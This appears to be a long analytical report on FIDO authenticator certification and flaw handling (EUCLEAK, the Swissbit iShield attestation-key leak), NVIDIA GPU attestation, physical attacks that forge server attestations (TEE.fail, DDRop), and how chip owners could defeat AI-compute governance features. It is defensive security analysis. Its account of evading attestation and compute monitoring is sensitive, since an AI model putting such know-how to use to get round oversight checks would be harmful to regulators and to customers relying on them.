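Microsoft's list of eligible models includes several pairs of consumer and enterprise versions. For example, one YubiKey 5 Series with NFC has a different AAGUID from its "Enterprise Profile" counterpart. An employer can therefore allow only the enterprise version, which stops the attacker from using a key from an ordinary shop. The employer still needs the serial number to rule out an enterprise key that the vendor supplied to another company.

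## What happens when a certified device is found to be flawed

A bank or employer that filters devices needs FIDO's information to stay accurate after certification. A laboratory may evaluate an authenticator only once, and researchers may find a flaw years later, when many people already rely on it. FIDO Alliance policy sets out how FIDO and the vendor should respond. The EUCLEAK flaw, published in 2024, and its consequences for one vendor's security keys in 2025 give some idea of how much relying parties learn in practice.

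### Triage and scoring

The Security Secretariat hears about flaws from researchers, laboratories and vendors, and its staff also monitor security alerts. They first sort each flaw by urgency:

| Color | When it applies | First step | Time to score the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Attacks are under way, or people with little skill could attack many devices with readily available tools | Call with laboratories and FIDO's crisis team within 72 hours | 3 more business days |
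| Amber | The flaw will probably lead to an attack on many devices | Share details with the same people within 3 business days | 5 more business days |
| Green | An attack is unlikely or would not work on a large scale | Share details with laboratories and the security working group within 5 business days | 14 more business days |
| White | The flaw is outside the scope of certification | Mention it in a monthly bulletin | No score; the process ends |

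FIDO's example of a Green flaw is a theoretical one that an attacker could exploit only with special or new tools. Scoring a Green flaw can take 19 business days, while FIDO must score an Amber flaw within 8.

The total score is the attack potential. A low score means an easy attack, so the flaws with the lowest scores are the most urgent. The Security Secretariat then identifies which certified products have the flaw and sends each vendor a notice with the flaw's type and score.

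### Which flaws a vendor has to address

The vendor must first acknowledge the notice, within 5 business days for a Basic attack and 60 for a High one. Whether it has to do anything more depends on the score and on the product's certification level. FIDO's policy gives these deadlines for corrective action, in days from the notice:

| Attack potential | L1 | L1+ | L2 | L3 | L3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
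| No Rating | – | – | – | 90 | 90 |
| Basic | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Enhanced-Basic | No action | – | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Moderate | No action | No action | No action | 365 | 365 |
| High | No action | No action | No action | No action | 365 |
| Beyond High | No action | – | No action | No action | No action |

A dash means that FIDO lists no deadline for that combination.

In the earlier example, an expert breaks a security key within a week using specialized equipment, an attack rated Enhanced-Basic at L1 and L2. If the key has an L1 certificate, the vendor must answer FIDO's notice within 15 business days but does not have to fix the flaw. If it has an L2 certificate, the vendor must take corrective action within 150 days.

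A certification level therefore also determines which flaws a vendor has to deal with later. An L1 key and an L2 key could contain the same flawed chip, and only the L2 key's vendor would have to act. That is defensible, because the L1 vendor never promised to stop an expert with specialized equipment. But a relying party that accepts L1 devices should expect some of them to have known flaws that no one has to fix.

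The rules are less clear above L2. A note in the policy says the process is "only relevant to Level 1 and Level 2 Certification" for now, but the policy lists deadlines for every level. FIDO says future versions may change the deadlines for higher levels. So it is uncertain whether an L3+ vendor has to meet any deadline, even though buyers pay for L3+ because they expect the most protection.

A smaller problem is that the L1+ scale puts the easiest attacks in a "No Rating" category, which the L1+ deadlines omit. This is probably an oversight, since an easier attack should not give the vendor more freedom.

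FIDO can also rescore an attack, and each new notice replaces the old one and starts a new deadline period. Suppose an L2 vendor is 140 days into its 150-day period when someone publishes a tool that leads FIDO to rescore the attack as Basic. The vendor then gets another 90 days, so its deadline moves from day 150 to day 230 even though the flaw has become easier to exploit.

### What counts as corrective action

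Under the policy, a vendor can meet the deadline by filing any one of the following:

- an application for a delta certification, which covers changes to the existing product
- an application for a new certification, together with a request to revoke the old one
- a request to revoke the certificate without replacing it
- a dispute over the attack-potential score

The vendor only has to file the paperwork by the deadline, not finish the process or put a repaired product on sale.

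A vendor that applies for a delta certification for a corrected product must also give FIDO an action plan, which must at least state that the vendor intends to release the new version and include a timeline. FIDO uses these plans to estimate how much risk remains in the market, but says it "will not monitor or enforce" them. A vendor could apply on day 149, certify its corrected firmware some months later and then release it late or not at all.

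Certification is voluntary, and FIDO cannot order a company to recall a flawed product. The bigger difficulty is that many security keys cannot receive new firmware after they leave the factory. For these keys, a delta certification covers only newly made devices, and older ones remain flawed until their owners replace them.

### Suspension and revocation

FIDO suspends the certificate of a vendor that misses a deadline. A vendor suspended for not answering the notice can end the suspension by answering, but its deadline for corrective action stays the same. After 180 days of suspension, FIDO revokes the certificate permanently. It does not suspend or revoke certificates over attacks rated Beyond High.

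If an L2 key has an Enhanced-Basic flaw and the vendor never responds to FIDO, FIDO suspends the certificate after 15 business days and revokes it 195 days after the notice. If the vendor replies but then does nothing, FIDO suspends the certificate on day 150 and revokes it on day 330.

FIDO's staff are supposed to update the metadata file whenever the state of a certificate changes, provided the vendor has listed the product there. However, FIDO's specification for the file has a status for revoked certificates but none for suspended ones. A server that reads only the file may therefore receive no warning until the certificate is revoked, almost 11 months after FIDO notified the vendor. The policy also provides for a public list of certified authenticators on FIDO's website, but few relying parties are likely to check it by hand each time a customer registers a key.

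A vendor can reverse a suspension by obtaining a delta certification. The certificate keeps its original date, so a later buyer may not notice the suspension.

### EUCLEAK

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), a paper from NinjaLab, a French company that tests security chips, described a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, the software that performs operations such as signing on Infineon's security chips. The time taken by one step in creating a signature depended on a secret number. By measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions during that step, an attacker could work out the private key and copy the authenticator for the account that used that key.

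Roche carried out the full attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a security key from Yubico. The flaw affects every YubiKey 5 Series device with firmware older than version 5.7. Roche also found strong signs of it in newer Infineon chips, including a TPM, and suspected that it affected every Infineon security chip running the library. Infineon neither clearly confirmed nor denied this.

The flaw went unnoticed from 2010 to 2024, while chips with the vulnerable code passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and almost 30 smaller reviews of changes. The TPMs passed at AVA_VAN.4 and the other chips at AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade for resistance to attack. FIDO accepts AVA_VAN.4 from an outside certification as evidence for L3+, its top level, so a chip with this flaw could have supplied that evidence.

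Those 80 evaluations were probably far from independent. Many covered closely related chips or new versions of the same library, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued most of the certificates. Evaluators often reuse earlier results, so an early mistake can go unnoticed through many reviews. Still, specialists missed a flaw in one of the chip's main functions for 14 years. Roche's team had also found a comparable flaw in 2021 in older NXP chips, which Google used in its Titan security key. The highest certificates are good evidence that an attack will take unusual skill, but weaker evidence that no practical attack exists.

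Once Roche had worked out the attack, the cost of repeating it was moderate:

| What the attacker needs | Roche's estimate |
|---|---|
| Access to the device | A few minutes |
| Equipment, including a computer | About €10,000 |
| The better oscilloscope used on the YubiKey | About €30,000 more, probably unnecessary |
| Calculation afterwards | About 24 hours, or under one hour with more development |

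The attacker also has to open the key's case, and Roche did not study how to close it again without the owner noticing. If the website uses the key as a second factor, the attacker needs the password too. The attacker must also take separate measurements for every account. The attack is therefore useless for ordinary phishing, which targets thousands of people from a distance, but could be worthwhile against a particular executive or official. NinjaLab advised people to keep using affected keys, since logging in without one is more dangerous.

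### How Infineon and Yubico responded

Roche reported the flaw to both companies on 19 April 2024 and said NinjaLab expected to publish in early September. Yubico confirmed within a week that the flaw affected its YubiKey 5 Series. It was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, and it released firmware 5.7 with the new library in May. Roche checked newly bought keys and found this attack did not work on them.

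Infineon reported on 26 July that it had a working fix. It offered to send NinjaLab a chip with the fix, but Roche declined because the fix would be hard to verify without the source code, which Common Criteria laboratories can inspect. When NinjaLab published its findings on 3 September, it knew of no Common Criteria evaluation that the fixed library had passed.

Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) appeared the same day. Owners could not install the new firmware on their existing keys because Yubico blocks all firmware updates, arguing that an update can introduce new flaws. The company offered no general replacement program. It rated the flaw 4.9 out of 10 on a standard severity scale and told customers to keep hold of their keys and promptly remove any lost key from their accounts.

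This was reasonable advice for most individuals, since an attacker needs the physical key. Blocking updates also has a security benefit, because it stops attackers from using the update process to install malicious firmware. But it also leaves a flaw found after 14 years in every affected key still in use.

FIDO does not publish its scores, so outsiders do not know how it rated EUCLEAK. A rough estimate shows how much the outcome depends on judgment. An expert (6 points) who repeats the published attack within a week (1) with specialized equipment (4) and public information (0) scores 11 points before counting access to the key. An L2 vendor must act if borrowing someone's key unnoticed counts as easy (1), which brings the total to 12, or Enhanced-Basic, but not if it counts as moderately difficult (4), which brings the total to 15, or Moderate.

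People other than Roche had a reason to repeat the work. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that in late 2024 someone asked the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack.

FIDO might also have triaged the flaw as White for L1 and L2 devices, because it requires resistance to physical attack only at L3 and above. That rating would be consistent with the levels, but it would overlook a way EUCLEAK could harm relying parties whose users never lose their keys.

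### The iShield Key 1

Yubico warned in its September 2024 advisory that an attacker could recover the attestation key and build a fake YubiKey whose attestations would pass every check. It suggested that organizations worried about fakes ask for an additional credential that does not depend on the flawed signing code.

Swissbit, a maker of storage and security products, used the Infineon library in its iShield Key 1 series. It learned of EUCLEAK in September 2024 and introduced fixed firmware, version 3.35.0, in October, but devices that customers already had could not receive it. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* warned that an attacker could extract login keys from the older devices, and suggested that only nation-states or similarly well-resourced attackers were likely to succeed. Based on Roche's equipment costs, many more groups could probably afford the attack, although few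 would have the skill. The advisory did not mention the attestation key.

In July 2025, BSI told Swissbit that an attacker could recover the attestation key from an iShield Key 1 with the old firmware. Swissbit had never changed that key, so devices with the repaired firmware were still signing their attestations with it. A relying party could therefore no longer tell any genuine iShield Key 1 from a fake.

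Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2025-01* (2025) followed in September and told organizations to stop trusting attestations from both models in the series, the iShield Key Pro and the iShield Key FIDO2, whatever their firmware version. The later iShield Key 1.1 and iShield Key 2 series were not affected.

An attacker who has a leaked attestation key and briefly takes over an employee's session could register a program that poses as an iShield key, even if the employer enforces attestation. The leaked key does not open anyone's account, and the repaired firmware still protects login keys.

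An attestation key is also easier to steal than a particular person's login key. The attacker can buy an old iShield Key 1, spend weeks on it and destroy it in the process, rather than having to borrow a victim's device and return it unnoticed. In the rough scoring above, access would count 0 points instead of 1 or 4, for a total of 11, which is Enhanced-Basic. According to Token2, a rival vendor that runs a viewer for FIDO's metadata file, both iShield models have L1 certificates. At that level and score, Swissbit would not have had to take corrective action.

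Registrations from before the leak are harder to assess. A security key that an employee registered in 2023 is probably genuine, because the attack was not yet public. But nobody knows when someone first extracted the attestation key, so an employer with high security needs may want to inspect its employees' security keys by hand or replace them.

### Why devices share an attestation key

Swissbit could have avoided the problem by giving every device its own attestation key, but that would have reduced users' privacy. Each key's certificate would identify a single device, like a serial number. If someone registered the same device with a bank and a dating site, the two could compare certificates and discover that they had the same customer.

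Vendors share one key across a batch of devices and, according to Swissbit, typically change it after making at least 100,000. Larger batches improve privacy but increase the damage if the key leaks.

If Swissbit had changed the attestation key when it introduced the repaired firmware in October 2024, relying parties could have rejected attestations made with the old key and still accepted those made with the new one. FIDO's metadata format allows this, because a warning can include the certificate of the affected batch.

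Swissbit does not say why it kept the key. Perhaps it had not yet made 100,000 devices, and a new key would have left two smaller batches with less privacy in each. Most users would lose little from that, whereas an attestation key that an attacker can extract no longer serves its purpose. A vendor that repairs a flaw in its signing code should normally replace every key that the old code used, including those that identify the product.

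### How an "update available" entry can mislead

The iShield case also shows a weakness in FIDO's rule that an UPDATE_AVAILABLE report at the end of the list should cover all earlier problems.

Suppose FIDO had listed EUCLEAK for the iShield Key 1 when Swissbit repaired the firmware. The entry might have looked like this, with a simplified version number:

| Date | Status | Firmware |
|---|---|---|
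| September 2024 | USER_KEY_PHYSICAL_COMPROMISE | Before 3.35.0 |
| October 2024 | UPDATE_AVAILABLE | 3.35.0 |

A server that treated the latest report as a full repair would have accepted any iShield Key 1 that appeared to have the new firmware. This would have been correct for login keys, but the update did not fix the attestation key, and from July 2025 Swissbit knew that attestations from repaired devices were no more trustworthy than those from vulnerable ones. FIDO would have needed to add an ATTESTATION_KEY_COMPROMISE warning, and a server that had treated the flaw as fixed would have had to reassess the devices.

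The firmware version in the attestation certificate would not have helped either. Old and new devices shared one attestation key, so an attacker with the leaked key could copy a newer device's certificate and produce signatures that matched it. The fake device would then appear to run the repaired firmware.

The word "available" is also misleading for devices that cannot receive updates. An administrator might read the entry and tell employees to install version 3.35.0, when they would have to buy new keys. Each update report would be clearer if it stated whether existing devices can install the update and which earlier warnings the update resolves.

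### What the metadata file lists

In practice, the file may not have contained any record of the problem. At the end of August 2026, Token2's *Swissbit iShield Key FIDO2* showed only certification entries for this model, the latest from 16 January 2024. It showed no warning about login keys or the attestation key and no update report, although Swissbit had told organizations almost a year earlier to stop trusting the model's attestations.

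Token2's viewer might omit some information from FIDO's signed file, and its main list and detailed entry give different dates for the same model. But if the warnings are missing from the file too, a login service that relies on it has no reason to reject a fake iShield Key FIDO2. The fake would pass the attestation check because the entry still contains the root certificate used in that check.

The status of the affected YubiKeys is less certain, but several Yubico models evidently kept their L2 grade after EUCLEAK. In May 2026, Token2's list included them at L2 with dates from March 2023, more than a year before firmware 5.7. One belongs to the YubiKey 5 FIPS Series, which Yubico names as affected on older firmware. The list does not give each model's full history, so FIDO may have added warnings that do not appear there.

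Keeping the L2 grade is consistent with FIDO's rules, since L2 does not cover physical attacks. A missing warning about the iShield would be harder to justify, because FIDO has a status for a leaked attestation key, and a forged attestation harms relying parties at every level. FIDO's policy may partly explain such an omission. Under the policy, staff must update the file when the state of a certificate changes. But an L1 vendor that answers its notice about an Enhanced-Basic flaw keeps its certificate in good standing, so that rule would not prompt a warning.

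### Secrecy and public warnings

FIDO's secrecy policy makes warnings less likely. The Security Secretariat must never tell other FIDO staff, members or working groups which company or product has a flaw. Sharing even anonymous information requires the vendor's approval. Taken literally, this rule could delay triage, because the Secretariat has 72 hours to discuss a Red flaw with the laboratories and the vendor might be slow to approve. FIDO may send bulletins and alerts to affected vendors and laboratories, but the policy does not list relying parties as recipients.

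These secrecy rules conflict with the metadata file, which contains public warnings about particular models. The policy does not specify when secrecy ends and FIDO may publish a warning.

There are good reasons to keep a flaw secret at first. Vendors need time to prepare a repair before attackers learn what to look for. Yubico had more than four months between NinjaLab's message and the publication of EUCLEAK, and it was already selling repaired keys when the flaw became public. FIDO's working groups consist of competing companies, which could use early news of a rival's flaw to win customers. A vendor that expects immediate publicity will also be less willing to report a flaw it discovers itself.

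Early warnings can also be wrong or exaggerated. If FIDO had published an alarming notice about YubiKeys in April 2024, some people might have gone back to passwords and become easier to phish.

Secrecy is harder to defend once the vendor has finished its repair or decided not to make one. The relying party bears the losses from a successful attack, and if the devices cannot be updated, it also has to respond. It can reject new registrations, ask for additional proof or replace its employees' keys, but only if it knows about the flaw. Disclosure is especially important for flaws that an L1 vendor does not have to fix, since they may never be repaired.

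Secrecy no longer protected anyone after September 2025, because Swissbit had named both iShield models on its website. Attackers would have learned nothing new from a warning in FIDO's file, but the warning would have reached every server that downloads the file. Swissbit's advisory reached only customers and people who happened to look for it.

A time limit would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. NinjaLab gave the vendors an expected publication date in its first message and kept to it. FIDO could similarly add a warning to the file when the vendor publishes an advisory, a repaired product goes on sale or the deadline for corrective action passes, whichever comes first. It would need to set a separate date for flaws that require no such action. The warning could give a status code and the affected versions without technical details. Even that would show attackers which product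 to examine, so some delay is still worthwhile for a flaw that nobody else has found.

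## What AI chip attestation proves today and who vouches for it

NVIDIA's data center GPUs, which are widely used for training and running AI models, avoid some of the problems of the iShield Key 1. Each GPU has its own attestation key, so a leaked key compromises one chip instead of a whole product line. Its attestations also include measurements, which are fingerprints of the chip's current firmware and settings. However, NVIDIA itself supplies nearly everything a verifier needs to check an attestation, and the result includes no independent grade of how well the hardware resists attack.

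### The roles in an attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published a common vocabulary for attestation. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the roles below and gives FIDO as one example, with the authenticator as the attester and the website as the relying party. The other FIDO counterparts in the table are the closest matches.

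| Role | What it does | In FIDO | For an NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | Authenticator | The GPU and the server's CPU |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | The vendor, and FIDO through its levels | NVIDIA |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the known-good values | The vendor, but only for a minimum firmware version | NVIDIA |
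| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The website's server | NVIDIA's cloud service, or software the customer runs |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The website or employer | A cloud customer, auditor or agency |

One organization can be both verifier and relying party, as a website usually is. An auditor of AI chips could also fill both roles, or it could leave the checking to NVIDIA's cloud service and act on the signed result.

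Reference values matter much more for GPUs than for authenticators, because a verifier can learn little from a GPU's measurements without knowing what they should be. A FIDO attestation contains no firmware measurement for the website to compare.

A certification level would fit under the endorser's role. According to Birkholz and colleagues, an endorsement can describe how a device resists attacks and protects its secrets. The endorser is typically the manufacturer but can be another party. They also distinguish low protection, such as isolation by an ordinary operating system, from moderate protection in a restricted environment and high protection against physical attacks on the chip. This resembles FIDO's progression from L1 through L2 to L3+, but their IETF document doesn't set tests or award grades.

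### One GPU attestation, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to run an AI model on patient records, using a server with an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU rented from a cloud provider. It doesn't want the provider to see the records, so it uses confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. The hospital's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a section of the server that the provider's software should be unable to read. The server's CPU creates this protected area with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode extends it to the GPU.

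Before sending any records, the hospital checks the GPU. NVIDIA's documents describe roughly this process:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that software, firmware and the host computer never see this key. NVIDIA also runs the certificate authority for its devices.
2. When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. NVIDIA's driver, running in the virtual machine, then sets up an encrypted session with the GPU.
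3. The hospital's software sends the GPU a fresh random number, much like the challenge in a FIDO registration. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number and its measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificate chain to NVIDIA's root.
5. It downloads two signed files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the firmware that starts the GPU, and compares them with the measurements.
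6. It asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked, including those behind the reference values.
7. It produces a result, with an overall pass or fail and the outcome of each check.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that programs can use the GPU only after attestation succeeds. The hospital can then release the key that decrypts its model or records.

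NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* says the hospital can run the verifier locally or use the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS, the service runs in a protected environment that can attest, and signs its results in a standard format. Another application can therefore check that a result came from NVIDIA without repeating the whole process.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service lists what the GPU measures, including the hardware configuration, the firmware, the chip's state during startup and operation, and low-level code loaded by the driver. It also lists "signed opaque data", which NVIDIA describes as proprietary. An outsider can confirm that this data matches the reference value but may not know what it represents.

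The hospital also needs evidence from the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the relying party checks both the GPU report and a signed statement from an Intel CPU. The CPU's statement covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. The GPU report covers the GPU's firmware and settings but does not identify the AI model or the hospital's program.

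A working GPU can fail attestation without having been tampered with. Some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. This changes their measurements, and NVIDIA warns that drivers older than version r550.127.05 do not recognize the change, so attestation can fail. A revoked certificate is more serious. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement.

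### What the result covers

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the attestation result. The fields include the GPU's model and unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. The current version also reports when each certificate expires and, if NVIDIA revoked it, why. It includes a warning for certificates that are on hold, a status that FIDO's metadata lacks.

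The result has no separate field for confidential-computing mode. The mode presumably affects the measured settings, so a GPU in the wrong mode should fail the comparison. A separate field would still be useful because NVIDIA also offers a developer mode. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, this mode keeps the encryption but allows access to performance counters, which are off in the full mode and can reveal something about the work in progress.

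No field gives the GPU's location, its owner or the total amount of computing it has done. This matters little to the hospital, which mainly wants to keep its records private, but it could matter a great deal to an agency enforcing rules on AI computing. If the agency checks a GPU on Monday morning, it learns that the chip is genuine and was running approved firmware at that moment, but not which company used it for the rest of the week or for how many hours.

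NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, which is also a limitation. Repeating it would give the agency more recent information about the firmware, but still no record of how the chip was used.

Even with a genuine attestation, the hospital may not know which computer is receiving its data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. An attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and then divert the client's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The weakness affected real systems, including one that Meta uses to process WhatsApp data.

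The result also contains no measure of how strong the protection is. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU, does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. Blackwell GPUs encrypt both. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* says the two generations produce results with the same structure and content, and each can pass. The model field shows the GPU's generation, but the verifier has to find out elsewhere how the protections differ.

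### Who vouches at each step

The hospital depends on these parties:

| What the check needs | Who supplies it | Can the customer choose someone else? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU certificate and root | NVIDIA | No |
| GPU reference values | NVIDIA | No, but it can use a local copy |
| Revocation status | NVIDIA | No, but it can use a local copy |
| Verification of the GPU report | NVIDIA's cloud service | Yes |
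| Evidence about the CPU | Intel or AMD | Only by choosing another CPU |
| Independent security grade | No one | – |

The customer has the most choice over who runs the check. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, can examine the CPU's evidence itself. For the GPU, it either forwards the report to NVIDIA or uses a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier. Intel says even the local verifier gets its reference values and revocation status through NVIDIA. A second company can therefore repeat the comparison, but NVIDIA still decides which measurements are correct.

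NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system for customers that cannot connect to NVIDIA's cloud. It runs on the customer's premises, stores copies of the reference values and revocation data, and requires an agreement with NVIDIA. NVIDIA also forbids production use of the research version of its attestation services, so an auditor would need to arrange suitable terms before relying on them.

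There are good reasons for NVIDIA to have most of these roles. It writes the firmware, so it knows better than anyone what the measurements should be. It can also withdraw a bad certificate quickly, without waiting for a committee. Customers already depend on NVIDIA to build the chip honestly, and a separate source of reference values would not change that. The arrangement is probably adequate for the hospital as long as the hospital trusts NVIDIA more than it trusts the cloud provider.

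The arrangement is weaker for checking NVIDIA's own work. If NVIDIA approved firmware with a serious flaw, the measurements would match the reference values and the GPU would pass. Like any vendor, NVIDIA might also have commercial reasons to delay a warning. FIDO also relies on vendors for root certificates, but its metadata file lists them with a certification level, and sometimes a warning, from an organization other than the vendor.

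*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent study of the security of NVIDIA's GPUs, calls NVIDIA's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how its parts fit together before they could test whether data stayed protected between CPU and GPU. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA. Independent reviews like this are useful, but the attestation result includes none of their conclusions.

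NVIDIA's attestation services also collect IP addresses and unique GPU identities, information that the verifier may not have. This could give the company a rough idea of where some of its chips are, but an IP address is poor evidence of location because the request may come from a verifier in another country.

### How other vendors compare

Intel and AMD supply the CPUs in a confidential GPU server, and each vouches for its own processors. AMD (2026), a security bulletin, has a column for the version values that a verifier should expect in SEV-SNP attestations after a fix. This resembles the minimum firmware version in FIDO's metadata, but has the advantage that the CPU's attestation includes a version to check against the bulletin. Intel's system can also report that a machine is "UpToDate", but attacks on machines with that status have shown that it does not guarantee security.

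The vendors' AI accelerators, chips built mainly for AI work, are harder to compare. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's GPU system as the only one of its kind for accelerators entering large-scale use. AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips therefore had no equally widespread system at that time. These chips may still have been able to attest, because a chip can sign a statement about its firmware without offering a protected environment for customers' data.

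To compare these accelerators with NVIDIA's, a verifier would need to know who issues each chip's certificate, who publishes its reference values and revocations, and whether anyone but the vendor can run the check. Google's answers would need particular care because it both designs TPUs and operates large numbers of them, so its attestations could amount to a data center's owner vouching for itself. A customer that already trusts Google may accept this, but it would be weak evidence for an agency checking Google's compliance.

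The data formats differ too, even within one company. NVIDIA uses one format for its GPUs' reference values, while its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes another for its network devices. A verifier can convert different vendors' evidence into results with a common format, as Birkholz and colleagues suggest, but a "pass" from one vendor could still indicate much weaker protection than a "pass" from another.

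### Physical attacks on server attestation

Confidential GPU computing depends on the CPU, and since 2025 researchers have published several inexpensive attacks on server CPUs. These attacks require physical access to the server, which its owner or operator already has.

| Attack | Made public | Affected processors | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap and Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon | Attacks on SGX, an older Intel technology for protecting programs |
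| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel's 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD's Zen 5 | Forged attestations on Intel; stolen signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Forged attestations on Intel; interference with protected virtual machines on both |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting attestation keys from Intel machines that had the fully trusted "UpToDate" status. Those keys could be used to sign false statements about software running without any protection. The paper puts the equipment cost at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 cited in earlier work for comparable equipment, and says a computer hobbyist could build the setup.

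As a result, Chuang and colleagues were able to run GPU workloads without any confidential-computing protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. They could also present an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own.

They did this with a stolen CPU key and did not report extracting a key from the GPU. Intel's documentation says the CPU's protected environment establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data passing between them. If an attacker can forge the CPU's evidence, a genuine GPU report no longer shows that this GPU is doing the work, or that the work is protected. The hospital could receive valid signatures for both the CPU and the GPU and still send its records to an unprotected machine.

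*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack in which a small, low-cost device can also lead to forged attestations on Intel's TDX, so TEE.fail is harder to dismiss as an isolated case. The researchers coordinated disclosure with Intel and AMD.

Intel and AMD both said their products are not meant to stop the TEE.fail attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept to the company's earlier position on this type of physical attack. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to provide mitigations. A fix would also be difficult because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it could not change the memory encryption in existing CPUs through an update.

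The vendors' position is reasonable if the operator keeps strangers away from its servers. The newer designs also offer benefits in return for weaker protection. For example, the server version of Intel's technology protects up to a terabyte of memory, enough for much larger programs than the older version, which protected up to 512 megabytes. AMD has also fixed a different flaw that required physical access, even though it considered the flaw out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports fixes released in December 2025.

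But many customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the operator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the technology as a way to keep a cloud provider from seeing what a customer is computing. The provider has physical access to its own servers, so excluding physical attacks leaves out one of the most obvious potential attackers.

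The vendors also differ in which attacks they claim to protect against. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as one of NVIDIA's goals, including attacks that use devices attached to a computer's DDR memory. That memory is connected to the CPU, so NVIDIA depends on Intel or AMD to protect it, and both exclude this kind of attack. A customer who read only NVIDIA's white paper could easily overestimate how well the whole server is protected.

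Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects were responding by adopting location checks or lists of individual CPUs known to be in secure facilities. These measures suit the hospital if it trusts the provider's guards and technicians but worries about software attacks. They help an agency much less if it is investigating the data center's owner, who controls the building and the guards.

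TEE.fail and DDRop attack the connections between chips, and an L3 authenticator should withstand attacks of this kind. A server CPU that cannot stop them would therefore fall short of L3's standard for physical resistance, even if it resisted malware well. The verifier cannot learn this from today's attestation results, and an affected server can still have an up-to-date CPU and pass every GPU check.

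## What assurance levels for AI chips would have to measure

People who log in with a security key usually want it to stay secure because it protects their own accounts, so FIDO's levels describe outside attackers, such as malware, remote criminals or thieves. But an AI chip may need protection from its owner. Several proposals for regulating AI computing depend on governance features, which are chip functions that support a rule, for example by reporting the chip's location or how much computing it has done. An owner who finds the rule burdensome has a reason to defeat the feature.

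### How the owner changes the score

The owner of a chip has advantages on most of the factors in FIDO's attack-potential score:

| Factor | Thief with a stolen security key | Owner of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Days, until the victim cancels the key | Months or years |
| Access | Perhaps one device, hard to obtain | Complete, with many spare samples |
| Expertise | Usually limited | Can hire specialists |
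| Equipment | Usually limited | Can buy or rent a laboratory |
| Knowledge | Public information | Public information and any documents the vendor gives large customers |

Suppose extracting a signing key takes an expert (6 points) a month (4), using specialized equipment (4) and public information (0). If a thief would find it difficult to get the device, access adds 10 points, for a total of 24, which is High in FIDO's table for L1 and L2. Access adds no points for the owner, who already has the device, so the same attack scores 14, or Moderate.

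The remaining points also deter an owner less than a thief. A thief gains nothing from a month of laboratory work if the victim cancels the key on the second day, but an owner can easily wait. An owner of 10,000 chips could destroy 50 of them while developing the attack and lose only half a percent of the total.

The cost of repeating the attack then matters most:

cost of evasion ≈ cost of developing the attack + number of chips × cost of repeating it

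If an attack costs $2 million to develop and $20,000 to repeat, using it on 10,000 chips costs about $202 million. If each repetition needs only a $200 gadget, the total is $4 million. FIDO's smartcard table scores development and repetition separately, so it is a better starting point for AI chips than the table for L1 and L2.

L1 would provide almost no assurance for AI chips, because it assumes a genuine operating system and the owner can install any system they like. L2, which the FIDO Alliance policy describes as a defense against large-scale software attacks, is more useful. It should withstand malware that has lasting control of the operating system, and a data center's administrators have the same control. An L2 chip should therefore stop an owner who only alters the driver. But the owner also controls the hypervisor, which L2 does not cover, and can open the server, which no L2 test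 involves.

### Cooperative and inspected operators

Many owners would never attack their own chips. A large cloud company has contracts to protect and employees who might report fraud. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides attackers into three tiers:

| Attacker | Likely methods | Suitable defense |
|---|---|---|
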